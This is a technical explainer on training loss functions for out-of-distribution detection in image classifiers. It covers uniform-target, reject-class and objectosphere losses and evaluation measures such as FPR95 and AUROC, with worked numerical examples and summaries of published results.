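# Loss Functions for Training Classifiers on Outliers: Uniform Targets, Reject Classes, Objectosphere and Energy Margins

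## The task, the notation and the measures

An image classifier sorts its inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a few kinds of animal. Out-of-distribution detection is the problem of recognizing an input that belongs to none of them. One family of methods trains the classifier on both its labeled examples and a second set of images from outside its classes. An extra term in the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) specifies what the classifier should output on those outside images. Researchers have proposed several such terms, and the choice among them can affect how well the classifier detects unfamiliar inputs, how accurately it labels familiar ones and how reliable its stated confidence is.

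Inputs from the distribution that the classifier learned to label are in-distribution (ID). Inputs from elsewhere that belong to none of its classes are out-of-distribution (OOD). The distinction depends on an input's class rather than its appearance. For example, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detection methods, treats a blurry photograph of a dog as ID for a classifier that has a dog class. It also grades OOD data by difficulty. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, photographs of other objects are near-OOD, while textures, scenery and house numbers are far-OOD.

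Auxiliary outliers are the OOD examples used in training. Their classes must differ from those of the OOD test images, or the test only measures whether the network recognizes outlier classes from training. Zhang and colleagues point out that the benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), let the two overlap. Open-set recognition studies nearly the same problem. According to Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, its tests usually hold back some classes of a single dataset, whereas OOD detection uses other datasets. The open-set literature calls auxiliary outliers "known unknowns".

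### From a forced choice to a threshold

A network with K classes ends in K raw numbers, the logits z_1 to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a classifier with K = 3 classes produces the logits (4, 1, 0) for an outlier. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3, so the probabilities are (0.936, 0.047, 0.017). The classifier assigns the outlier to class 1 with 94% confidence.

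Softmax has no output for "none of these". In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) write that it cannot give that answer "by construction". The three probabilities sum to one, so the largest is always at least 1/3. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so (104, 101, 100) gives the same probabilities as (4, 1, 0). Because it exponentiates the logits, even a modest lead of 3 over the runner-up makes the top class about 20 times as probable. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

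The same two researchers found that real digits tended to get even higher confidence, so confidence can help tell them from outliers. Let s(x) be any score that is higher for familiar inputs, and θ a threshold. If s(x) is at least θ, the classifier returns the class with the largest logit; otherwise it abstains. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest class probability as the score, now known as the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The outlier above has an MSP of 0.936, so the classifier accepts it at a threshold of 0.90 but abstains at 0.95. The stricter threshold also rejects every ID input that scores below 0.95. Training on outliers aims to separate the two groups of scores so that fewer ID inputs are rejected along with the outliers. How to choose θ when one kind of error is worse than the other is a separate question.

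### The objective and its three ingredients

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, gave the approach its usual form. Training minimizes

average over ID data of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · average over auxiliary outliers of [L_out(x′)]

where y is the correct class of x. The first term is the ordinary classification loss (cross-entropy), L_out is the outlier loss, and λ sets its weight. Hendrycks and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, having chosen values that left classification accuracy almost unchanged. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used 0.1 with a different outlier loss. Such numbers say little when compared across losses, because the losses run on different scales.

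Four outlier losses dominate the literature. The uniform-target loss pushes the predicted probability of every class toward 1/K on outliers. The objectosphere loss adds a penalty on the length of the feature vector, the internal representation from which the network computes its logits. A reject class is an extra output, number K+1, used as the label for every outlier. The energy-margin loss pushes the energy, E(x) = −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), above a set level on outliers. Unlike the probabilities, the energy changes when all logits rise by the same amount. The objectosphere and energy-margin losses also include a penalty on ID inputs, so the second term of their objective covers both ID inputs and outliers.

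A published method combines a loss with a choice of outliers to train on and a choice of score to compute at test time. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) set out to study these choices separately, and there is good evidence that each one matters. Dhamija and colleagues found that digit classifiers trained with CIFAR photographs as the outliers were not robust to handwritten letters, while training with letters gave robustness to the photographs too. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a 200-class network with the uniform-target loss, then replaced MSP with a score that uses all the class probabilities. On one test set of random noise, this raised the chance that an ID image outscored an outlier from 76.5% to 97.1% without retraining.

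The training method and the score also interact. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) combined five training methods with five scores. When the auxiliary outliers closely resembled the known classes, scores sensitive to the length of the feature vector worked well after training with a reject class but could do harm after objectosphere training. Researchers comparing losses therefore need to use the same outliers throughout and report which score they used.

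### Measuring detection

To illustrate the measures, suppose we test the three-class classifier on a toy set of 20 ID images and 20 OOD images. Its MSP is 0.40 on one ID image, 0.60 on another and at least 0.97 on the other eighteen. It is below 0.40 on fifteen of the OOD images and between 0.70 and 0.90 on four. The last OOD image is the outlier with an MSP of 0.936.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs that the classifier accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower values are better. In this example, accepting 19 of the 20 ID images puts the threshold at 0.60. Five of the 20 OOD images score higher, so FPR95 is 25%. The threshold depends only on the ID scores, so an engineer can set it without any OOD images.

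AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input gets a more familiar score than a random OOD input, with ties counted as half. The toy set has 400 such pairs. The eighteen confident ID images score as more familiar than the OOD image in all 360 of their pairs, and the other two do so in 15 pairs each, so AUROC is 390/400, or 97.5%. An uninformative score would give 50%. In the noise experiment of Hendrycks and Gimpel, the noise received 91% confidence on average but AUROC was 90%, so scores can be badly wrong as probabilities and still rank inputs well.

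AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the ranking of the scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that any strictly increasing transformation of the score leaves both measures unchanged. For example, squaring every MSP would lower the outlier's score from 0.936 to 0.876 without changing either result.

AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is in use, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a working system uses only one. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, a score derived from MSP, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Its AUROC against SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, was 89.9%. At the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it also accepted 50.9% of SVHN images.

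### Two quantities called FPR95

The meaning of "false positive" depends on which class is called positive, and papers differ on this. The 2018 Outlier Exposure paper treats outliers as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of outliers. In the toy set, catching 19 of the 20 outliers requires a threshold of about 0.92, which wrongly flags two ID images. The FPR95 under this definition is therefore 10%, compared with the 25% calculated earlier from the same scores.

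Published figures differ in the same way. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on SVHN, with plain MSP and no outlier training, Hendrycks and colleagues report an FPR95 of 28.8%. Liu and colleagues, who count ID as positive, report 48.5% for the same score and datasets. Each group trained its own network, but the AUROCs, which do not depend on the convention, are 91.8% and 91.9%, so the definition probably explains most of the gap. The 2018 FPR95 figures cannot be compared with those of later papers that use the other convention, even when they are close, as with the 4.8% and 4.4% that the two papers report for this pair after outlier training.

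Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, noticed that papers that cite one another switch between the two definitions without comment, and proposed a separate name for each. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) had already relabeled the Outlier Exposure version as a false negative rate. Neither change was widely adopted. *OpenOOD* treats ID as positive, while its 2023 successor treats OOD as positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) takes ID as positive, while *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) sets its threshold from the anomalous inputs. Knowing which class is positive does not always show which definition a paper uses, so it is safest to check the formula. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) treats OOD as positive in its precision-recall measure but defines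 FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs accepted.

A practical argument favors measuring the share of OOD inputs accepted over the false-alarm version. The false-alarm version sets its threshold from the test outliers, so the threshold changes with each OOD dataset. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that a deployed system needs a single threshold, chosen before anyone knows which outliers will appear.

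### Classification and confidence

FPR95 and AUROC don't measure whether an accepted ID input is classified correctly. Dhamija and colleagues introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve to measure both acceptance and correct classification. At each threshold, it plots the correct classification rate (CCR), the share of all known inputs that the classifier both accepts and labels correctly, against the false positive rate (FPR), the share of unknown inputs that it accepts as any known class. Suppose the classifier mislabels two ID images in the toy set, the one at 0.40 and one of the confident eighteen.

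| Threshold | ID images accepted | CCR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 20 of 20 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 19 of 20 | 90% | 25% |
| 0.92 | 18 of 20 | 85% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 18 of 20 | 85% | 0% |

The first row is ordinary accuracy with no abstention. Setting a threshold of 0.60 loses no correct classifications, because the one ID image it rejects was already misclassified.

Real curves can fall off far more steeply. Dhamija and colleagues tested a digit classifier, trained without outliers, on characters from the Devanagari script. At an FPR of 10%, it still accepted and correctly labeled 90% of digits. At 1% the figure was 8%, and at 0.1% it was zero. These differences appear at the far left of the plot, which is why *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) recommends a logarithmic FPR axis. It also notes that if many probabilities round to exactly 1, no threshold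 separates them, and the curve stops before it reaches the low rates. Some papers, including *GHOST* (2025), report the area under the curve, but *GHOST* warns that this area, like AUROC, averages over thresholds that nobody would use.

Calibration error is the gap between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. It is the only measure here that uses the confidence as a literal probability of being right. To estimate it, Hendrycks and colleagues sort predictions by confidence, divide them into groups of about 100, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each group. They then average either the absolute gaps or the squared gaps, taking the square root of the average in the second case. Suppose one group of 100 ID predictions has an average confidence of 0.90 and 80 correct answers, and another group of 100 has an average confidence of 0.60 and 60 correct answers.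 The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the mean absolute error is 0.05 and the root-mean-square error is about 0.07.

Outliers have no correct class, so Hendrycks and colleagues count every prediction on them as an error. If 100 outliers join the first group at confidence 0.90, only 80 of its 200 predictions are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows to 0.50, and the mean absolute error over all 300 predictions rises to 0.33. Calibration error therefore depends on the proportion of outliers in the test set, but FPR95 and AUROC do not. For the outlier with logits (4, 1, 0), the classifier's confidence is 0.936, even though no answer is correct. The lowest possible confidence from a three-class softmax is 1/3, which requires all three logits to be equal.

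## Cross-entropy toward a uniform distribution

The uniform-target loss trains a classifier to give every outlier the lowest confidence that softmax allows. It treats "equally likely to be any class" as the correct answer for an outlier and measures the error with cross-entropy, as in ordinary classification. For an ID image, the correct answer puts all the probability on one class, so the cross-entropy is −log p_y. For an outlier, the correct answer gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, so the cross-entropy is an average over all the classes:

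L_uniform = −(log p_1 + … + log p_K) / K

### What the loss does to the logits

By the definition of softmax, log p_k equals z_k minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials. Substituting this into the loss gives

L_uniform = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) − (z_1 + … + z_K) / K

The first term, the log-sum-exp, smoothly approximates the largest logit, and the second is the mean logit. The loss is therefore large when one logit is well above the mean. For the outlier with logits (4, 1, 0), the log-sum-exp is 4.07 and the mean is 1.67, so the loss is 2.40.

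The average of several exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of their average exponent, so the log-sum-exp exceeds the mean logit by at least log K, with equality only when all the logits are equal. With three classes, the minimum loss is log 3, or 1.10. The loss has no maximum because it grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. Many papers subtract log K, which doesn't affect training, and call the result the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution to the prediction. In the example, this divergence is 1.30.

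The gradient with respect to each logit is

∂L_uniform / ∂z_k = p_k − 1/K

which is (0.60, −0.29, −0.32) in the example. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers the first logit and raises the other two. If training could adjust the logits directly, a step of size 1 would change them to (3.40, 1.29, 0.32) and reduce the confidence from 0.936 to 0.857. In practice it adjusts the network's weights, which also changes the logits of ID images, and the ordinary classification loss resists any change that makes those images harder to classify.

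The three components of the gradient sum to zero, so the step leaves the mean logit at 1.67. Adding the same constant to every logit raises the log-sum-exp and the mean equally, so the loss doesn't change. For an outlier, the logits (1, 1, 1) and (50, 50, 50) both minimize the loss, although their energies are −2.10 and −51.10. Dhamija and colleagues found that outliers also tend to get short feature vectors under this loss, but the formula doesn't require this.

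### The difference from maximizing entropy

The uniform-target loss is lowest when all K probabilities are equal, which is also where the entropy of the prediction, H(p) = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K), is highest. The two objectives differ away from that point because entropy weights each logarithm by the classifier's own probability, while the uniform-target loss weights them all by 1/K. The loss is often described as maximizing entropy, but Dhamija and colleagues note that their loss is only similar to entropy.

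The difference matters most for outliers that the classifier confidently mislabels. The gradient of negative entropy is p_k(log p_k + H(p)). For logits of (4, 1, 0), it is (0.20, −0.13, −0.07), about a third the size of the uniform-target gradient. For logits of (10, 1, 0), the first component of the uniform-target gradient rises to 0.67, while the first component of the entropy gradient shrinks to 0.002. A classifier trained to maximize entropy would therefore get almost no correction on the outliers it mislabels most confidently, whereas the uniform-target loss has its largest gradients on them.

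*Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) replaces the KL divergence to uniform with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each probability and 1/K. This distance cannot exceed 1, and its gradient fades when a prediction is very confident. In the paper's own experiments, the method detected outliers better than the original loss, but it also adds a second regularization term, so the change of distance may not be the reason for the improvement.

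### One loss under three names

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, introduced the uniform-target loss for detecting outliers and called it the "confidence loss". They acknowledged that others had recently minimized a similar term for other purposes. Their first experiments showed how much the loss depends on the outliers used in training. At a threshold that accepted 95% of house numbers, a classifier trained on SVHN house numbers with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers rejected almost every image from two photograph collections it had never seen. With ordinary training, the same classifier rejected fewer than half of them.

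The reverse arrangement failed because the classifier learned to be uncertain about house numbers but few other outliers. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was trained with house numbers as the outliers, FPR95 fell from 86.3% to 0.2% on house numbers but rose from 86.0% to 89.5% on LSUN, a set of scene photographs.

Lee and colleagues responded by generating outliers instead of collecting them. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. They also rewarded the generator for images on which the classifier's prediction was close to uniform. Together, these two objectives favor images at the edge of the training data. Training the classifier on these images lowered FPR95 on LSUN to 60.9%. However, they tuned the loss weight and other settings separately for each set of test outliers,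 using 1,000 of its images, so their figures depend on some advance knowledge of the outliers the classifier will meet.

In 2018, Dhamija and colleagues published the same loss under the name "entropic open-set loss", using real images as outliers and no separate weight λ. They trained a digit classifier with Latin letters as outliers and tested it on the Devanagari characters that the ordinary classifier had handled poorly. At a false positive rate of 1%, the correct classification rate rose from 8% with the ordinary classifier to 96%. At 0.1%, it rose from zero to 87%.

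Their results on photographs were weaker. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and used half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, as outliers. At a false positive rate of 1%, the correct classification rate rose from 23% to 35% when the test outliers came from the other half of CIFAR-100, but fell from 46% to 43% when they were images of house numbers.

The third name, the Outlier Exposure loss, comes from the 2018 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, who credit the loss to Lee's group. Strictly, Outlier Exposure is a broader method that also applies to models that estimate the probability of an image and have no classes. For those models, Hendrycks and colleagues used a different loss, which requires outliers to be less probable than ID images by a margin. Later work on classifiers generally uses the name for the uniform-target loss. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*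 (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, still includes it among its standard methods and notes that it needs no change to the classifier's outputs.

### Detection with large sets of real outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether large, varied collections of real images could prepare a classifier for other kinds of outliers. They trained each classifier in the ordinary way, then fine-tuned it with the uniform-target loss at λ = 0.5, usually for ten passes over the ID data. For the SVHN and CIFAR classifiers, they took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, minus the images that also appear in CIFAR. For the Tiny ImageNet (200 object classes) and Places365 (365 scene classes) classifiers, they used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, minus the images in its standard 1,000-class subset.

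To choose λ without using the test outliers, they made artificial ones for validation, for example by cutting ID images into 16 patches and shuffling the patches. The test outliers ranged from random noise and textures to photographs of unfamiliar objects. The table gives averages over these test sets and ten runs, with MSP as the score. The false-alarm rate is the paper's own version of FPR95, which counts ID images wrongly flagged as outliers.

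| ID dataset | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The loss also worked on text. With Wikipedia sentences as the outliers, average AUROC rose from 82.1% to 99.3% for a classifier that sorts questions by type, and from 82.7% to 97.7% for one that sorts newsgroup posts by topic.

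The loss helps less than these averages suggest when outliers resemble the known classes. With CIFAR-10 images as the test outliers, the CIFAR-100 classifier's AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. The Places365 classifier, tested on 69 other kinds of scene, improved only from 61.5% to 63.1%, and its false-alarm rate stayed at about 87%. The loss helped more in some close cases, such as the CIFAR-10 classifier tested against CIFAR-100, where AUROC rose from 87.9% to 93.3%. Still, much of the average gain came from outliers that look quite different from the ID images.

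Hendrycks and colleagues also compared real outliers with generated ones. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with the GAN method of Lee's group, using the default settings in the published code for all test sets. Its AUROC was 89.6%, slightly above the 88.1% of an ordinary classifier. Fine-tuning the same network on real outlier images raised the AUROC to 97.2%. Since both stages push predictions toward uniform, the improvement probably comes mainly from using real outliers.

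### Using the loss as a score

Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the MSP score with the cross-entropy to uniform, the same quantity that training minimizes on outliers. High values indicate a familiar input.

The predictions (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) show what this adds. Both have an MSP of 0.50, but the cross-entropy to uniform is 1.16 for the first, close to the minimum of 1.10, and 2.00 for the second. The second prediction splits nearly all the probability between two classes and gives almost none to the third, as might happen with an ambiguous ID image. Under the new score, that near-zero probability counts as evidence that the input is familiar.

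The switch improved the average result on all four datasets tested. AUROC rose only slightly for CIFAR-10, from 97.8% to 97.9%, but more for Tiny ImageNet, from 92.2% to 95.5%, and Places365, from 90.6% to 92.5%. The false-alarm rate for Tiny ImageNet nearly halved, from 14.0% to 7.5%. A comparison of losses that uses only MSP may therefore understate how well this loss performs, especially with many classes.

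### Rare classes and the choice of target

A uniform target gives every class the same probability, which is a natural choice when the classes are equally common in the training data. But many real datasets are long-tailed, with a few classes supplying most of the examples and many classes having only a few each. A classifier tends to be less confident about classes it has rarely seen, and the uniform-target loss trains it to be less confident about outliers too. Low confidence can then indicate either a rare class or an outlier.

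*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes how long-tailed data causes detectors to mistake images of rare classes for outliers and classifiers to assign outliers to the common classes. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) shows the overlap in confidence between ID images and outliers. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with Outlier Exposure was less confident on ID images, and more confident on SVHN outliers, than one trained with the paper's own method.

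Hendrycks and colleagues suggested a simple remedy, which is to replace the uniform target with the class frequencies. If class k makes up a share f_k of the training data, the loss and its gradient become

L_freq = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) − (f_1 z_1 + … + f_K z_K)

∂L_freq / ∂z_k = p_k − f_k

An outlier's features don't indicate which known class is right, so the classifier relies on how common each class is. The researchers did not test this version, because the uniform target worked well enough on their datasets.

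Using class frequencies as the target also calls for a different score. Suppose the three classes in the running example make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the training data. The uniform target heavily penalizes the outlier's prediction of (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) for overconfidence. With the frequency target, the loss is 0.38, against a minimum of 0.36, so training barely changes the prediction. Even a perfectly trained classifier would give this outlier an MSP of 0.90, and an MSP threshold would usually accept it.

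The natural replacement is the cross-entropy from the class frequencies to the prediction. It clearly separates confident predictions for rare classes from outliers. A prediction of (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) scores 4.56, while an ideal outlier scores 0.36. But a confident prediction for the most common class, (0.99, 0.009, 0.001), scores only 0.50, so the risk of confusion with outliers moves from the rare classes to the common ones.

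Miao and colleagues raise a different objection to methods that fit the outliers' target to the long-tailed ID data. They argue that an accurate target is hard to obtain because nobody knows the real outliers in advance and the class imbalance is severe. Their method uses a reject class instead. *EAT* (2023) describes another approach, which adds a loss to push rare-class images and outliers apart in the network's internal representation. The uniform target is still a common starting point, and *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds on it.

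### Should an outlier keep its likeness to a class?

Even with balanced classes, the uniform target treats all outliers alike. A school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, but its target in a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks is still (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *AOE* that this discards useful information, a problem they call "over-softening".

Their argument starts from the gradient. After one step of size η on the logits, the gap between two of them changes from z_i − z_j to

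(z_i − z_j) − η(p_i − p_j)

The larger logit also has the larger probability, so the gap shrinks. In the running example, a step of size 1 reduces the gap between the first two logits from 3 to 2.11. Wan and colleagues argue that some shrinking is useful but too much harms detection. They define the separation as the average MSP on ID inputs minus the average MSP on outliers, and derive an upper bound:

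separation ≤ 1/(1 + exp(−μ_i)) − 1/(1 + (K−1)exp(−μ_o)) − c·v_o² + remainder

Here μ_i and μ_o are the average gaps between the top two logits on ID inputs and on outliers, v_o² is the variance of the gap on outliers, and c is positive and depends on K and μ_o.

This bound does not establish the objection, because it limits how large the separation can be without showing how large it is. For a given μ_i and ignoring the remainder, the bound is highest when the gap is zero on every outlier. Uniform predictions produce this zero gap, which is consistent with their having the lowest possible MSP. If preserving likeness to a class helps, the benefit must come from something else, such as better generalization to unseen outliers or less disturbance to ID predictions.

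In a separate argument about generalization, Wan and colleagues claim that a target at a moderate temperature is closer than the uniform target to an outlier's true relation to the classes. But they model that true relation as the classifier's own prediction plus a little random noise, so the argument assumes that the classifier's predictions about outliers are informative.

Their remedy, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE), builds each outlier's target from the classifier's current prediction. It divides the logits by a temperature T greater than 1 before applying softmax:

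q_T = softmax(z / T)

A higher temperature gives a flatter target. For logits of (4, 1, 0), T = 2 gives (0.74, 0.16, 0.10) and T = 10 gives (0.41, 0.31, 0.28). As T grows without limit, the target becomes uniform. The method learns T during training and discards it afterwards. In the version that trains everything jointly, the objective is

ID cross-entropy + α · [D(q_T, uniform) + D(softmax(z), q_T)]

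where α is a weight and D is a measure of the difference between two distributions, such as the KL divergence. The first D favors a flat target, and the second pulls the prediction toward that target. A second version alternates between updating T and updating the network. Whatever value T started from, it settled between 1.5 and 2 and then fell slightly toward the end of training.

AOE's target changes as the classifier learns. For any fixed T above 1, a prediction matches its own flattened copy only if it is uniform, so on the outliers alone AOE has the same ideal endpoint as the original loss. However, its gradient is smaller and depends on how the classifier currently ranks the classes. With T = 2 and the target held fixed for one step, the gradient in the example is (0.20, −0.12, −0.08), compared with (0.60, −0.29, −0.32) for the uniform target.

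### Testing the explanation with random labels

Wan and colleagues ran an ablation, replacing parts of their method to see how much they contribute. They trained with random targets, which contain no information about likeness to any class, and with fixed temperatures. The table gives FPR95, here the share of OOD images accepted, for these variants, the uniform target and joint training.

| Target for outliers | CIFAR-10 near-OOD | CIFAR-10 far-OOD | CIFAR-100 near-OOD | CIFAR-100 far-OOD |
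|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 19.8% | 13.1% | 30.7% | 54.8% |
| Random single class | 20.5% | 15.5% | 31.0% | 51.2% |
| Random soft distribution | 19.2% | 14.0% | 30.4% | 50.2% |
| Fixed temperature, T = 4.5 | 18.7% | 11.4% | 31.9% | 46.3% |
| AOE, joint training | 17.4% | 10.6% | 30.1% | 46.1% |

On CIFAR-100, random soft targets recover about half of AOE's improvement over the uniform target, for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. On CIFAR-10, they recover about a quarter of it for near-OOD images and do slightly worse than the uniform target for far-OOD images. Preserving likeness to a class therefore can't explain the whole gain on CIFAR-100, though it fits the CIFAR-10 results better.

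The benefit of random targets is surprising because cross-entropy is linear in the target. If training draws random labels evenly and afresh each time, their average effect equals that of the uniform target. Any consistent difference would have to come from the added noise. The difference could also be due to chance, since the far-OOD results on CIFAR-100 had standard deviations across runs of 2.8 percentage points for the uniform target and 4.3 for random soft targets.

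The ablation also lacks a run with the uniform target at a lower weight, which would be a useful control. It would test whether some of AOE's benefit comes simply from its smaller gradient, which in the running example is close to a third of the uniform-target gradient.

The results across test sets raise a further doubt, because about three quarters of the far-OOD gain on CIFAR-100 came from SVHN, where FPR95 fell from 51.8% to 24.7%. SVHN's house numbers do not obviously resemble the animals, plants and objects in CIFAR-100. Yet Wan and colleagues expect the method to help most when the auxiliary outliers partly resemble known classes, because the targets for very different outliers become nearly uniform anyway.

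### When the outliers include familiar images

The uniform-target loss also assumes that the auxiliary outliers contain none of the known classes, but a large web collection is likely to include some images of them. A trained classifier gives such an image a probability near 1 for one class and near 0 for the rest, which makes the loss very large. The loss therefore pushes predictions hardest toward uniform on images that the classifier has labeled correctly.

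Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, limit this effect by replacing −log p with the first t terms of its Taylor series around p = 1:

−log p ≈ (1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + … + (1−p)^t / t

The paper prints factorials in the denominators, but the first t terms of the series for −log p have denominators 1 to t. The full series is infinite at p = 0, whereas the truncated series is finite. The slope of the truncated series with respect to p is the slope of −log p multiplied by 1 − (1−p)^t. With t = 30, this factor is 0.76 for a class with a probability of 0.047 but only 0.003 for one with a probability of 0.0001. The loss therefore has little effect on classes that the classifier already gives a very low probability, which preserves confident predictions on familiar images.

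Fukuda and Aizawa tested one condition in which CIFAR images made up 90% of the auxiliary "outliers". The CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR95 was 16.8% with the original loss and 8.7% with the shortened series. For CIFAR-100, it was 78.0% with the original loss, worse than the 74.7% without outlier training, and 50.9% with the shortened series. With clean outliers, both losses gave 4.3% on CIFAR-10, but the shortened series still did better on CIFAR-100, with 41.5% against 50.1%.

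The number of terms needs tuning. About 20 to 30 worked best on CIFAR-10, while 300, the largest number tried, worked best on CIFAR-100. The shortened series also can't distinguish a familiar image from a real outlier that the classifier mislabels with near certainty, so it loses much of the strong correction that sets the uniform-target loss apart from maximizing entropy.

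## Objectosphere loss: controlling the length of the feature vector

The objectosphere loss acts on a classifier's probabilities, as the uniform-target loss does, but also on the feature vector F in the last hidden layer. It trains the network to produce long feature vectors for ID inputs and short ones for outliers.

The idea came from observing that an ordinary classifier produced shorter feature vectors for unfamiliar inputs. Dhamija and colleagues trained LeNet++, a small network with two features, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, without any outliers. Its feature vectors had an average length of 94.9 for test digits and 32.3 for Devanagari characters.

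Length matters because each logit is the product of F with a weight vector W_k for that class. If the layer has no bias terms (constants added to the logits), then

z_k = W_k · F = ||W_k|| · ||F|| · cos(α_k)

where ||·|| is the length of a vector and α_k is the angle between W_k and F. For given weights, the direction of F determines which class ranks first and its length determines by how much. Halving F changes the logits (4, 1, 0) to (2, 0.5, 0) and lowers the confidence from 0.936 to 0.736.

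Unknown inputs do not have shorter feature vectors than known ones in every network. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz et al., 2025) cites studies in which they had longer vectors, and finds no consistent pattern. Feature length is therefore an unreliable way to detect outliers with an ordinary classifier. The objectosphere loss is less affected because it trains the network to give outliers short vectors, but it still needs this effect to carry over from the auxiliary outliers to new ones.

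### The loss on one ID input and one outlier

The loss has one form for each kind of input:

ID input of class y: −log p_y + λ · max(ξ − ||F||, 0)²

outlier: L_uniform + λ · ||F||²

Here λ weights only the length penalty, and ξ is the minimum feature vector length for ID inputs. The penalty applies to ID vectors shorter than ξ and to outlier vectors of any length above zero.

Suppose the feature vector (3, 4), which has length 5, produces the logits (4, 1, 0). Let λ = 0.01 and ξ = 10. If the input is an ID image of class 1, the classification loss is 0.07 and the length penalty is 0.01 × (10 − 5)² = 0.25, for a total of 0.32. The classifier labels the image correctly with 94% confidence, so most of the loss comes from the length penalty. If the input is an outlier, the uniform-target loss is 2.40 and the length penalty is 0.01 × 5² = 0.25, for a total of 2.65.

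Gradient descent on these penalties moves F away from the origin for the ID image and toward it for the outlier. The two pushes are equally strong here because 5 is halfway between 0 and ξ. Neither penalty changes the direction of F, so the rest of the loss determines the choice of class.

If the final-layer weights stayed fixed, lengthening the ID vector to (6, 8) would remove its penalty and raise the confidence to 0.997. Shortening the outlier's vector to (0.6, 0.8) would reduce the logits to (0.8, 0.2, 0), the confidence to 0.50 and the uniform-target loss to 1.16, close to its minimum of 1.10.

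Some later papers write the ID penalty differently. Van den Bergh and colleagues use max(ξ − ||F||², 0), which compares ξ with the squared length. With ξ = 10, their version requires a length of only about 3.2, so values of ξ from different papers may not be comparable.

### What the two theorems prove

Dhamija and colleagues prove two theorems about outliers for networks without bias terms in the final layer. The first is that a zero feature vector F minimizes the uniform-target loss, because it makes every logit zero and equal logits minimize that loss.

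The minimum in the theorem is not necessarily unique, because a long vector can also produce equal logits if it points in a direction that the final layer ignores. Suppose a network has four features, where the first three are the logits and the fourth has no effect. The vector (0, 0, 0, 50) then gives a uniform prediction. But this prediction is fragile, because tilting the vector by 5 degrees toward the first feature raises the first logit to 4.36 and the confidence to 0.975. The same tilt applied to a vector of length 1 gives a confidence of only 0.35.

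The second theorem is that the length penalty removes these other minima. The penalty is positive for every nonzero vector, and the uniform-target loss cannot fall below its value at zero, so the zero vector is the only global minimum of the combined loss. For fixed final-layer weights, the combined loss is also convex in F, so it has no local minima elsewhere. But the theorem covers only the loss on a single outlier, and training adjusts weights that ID inputs share, so it may not bring every outlier's feature vector to zero.

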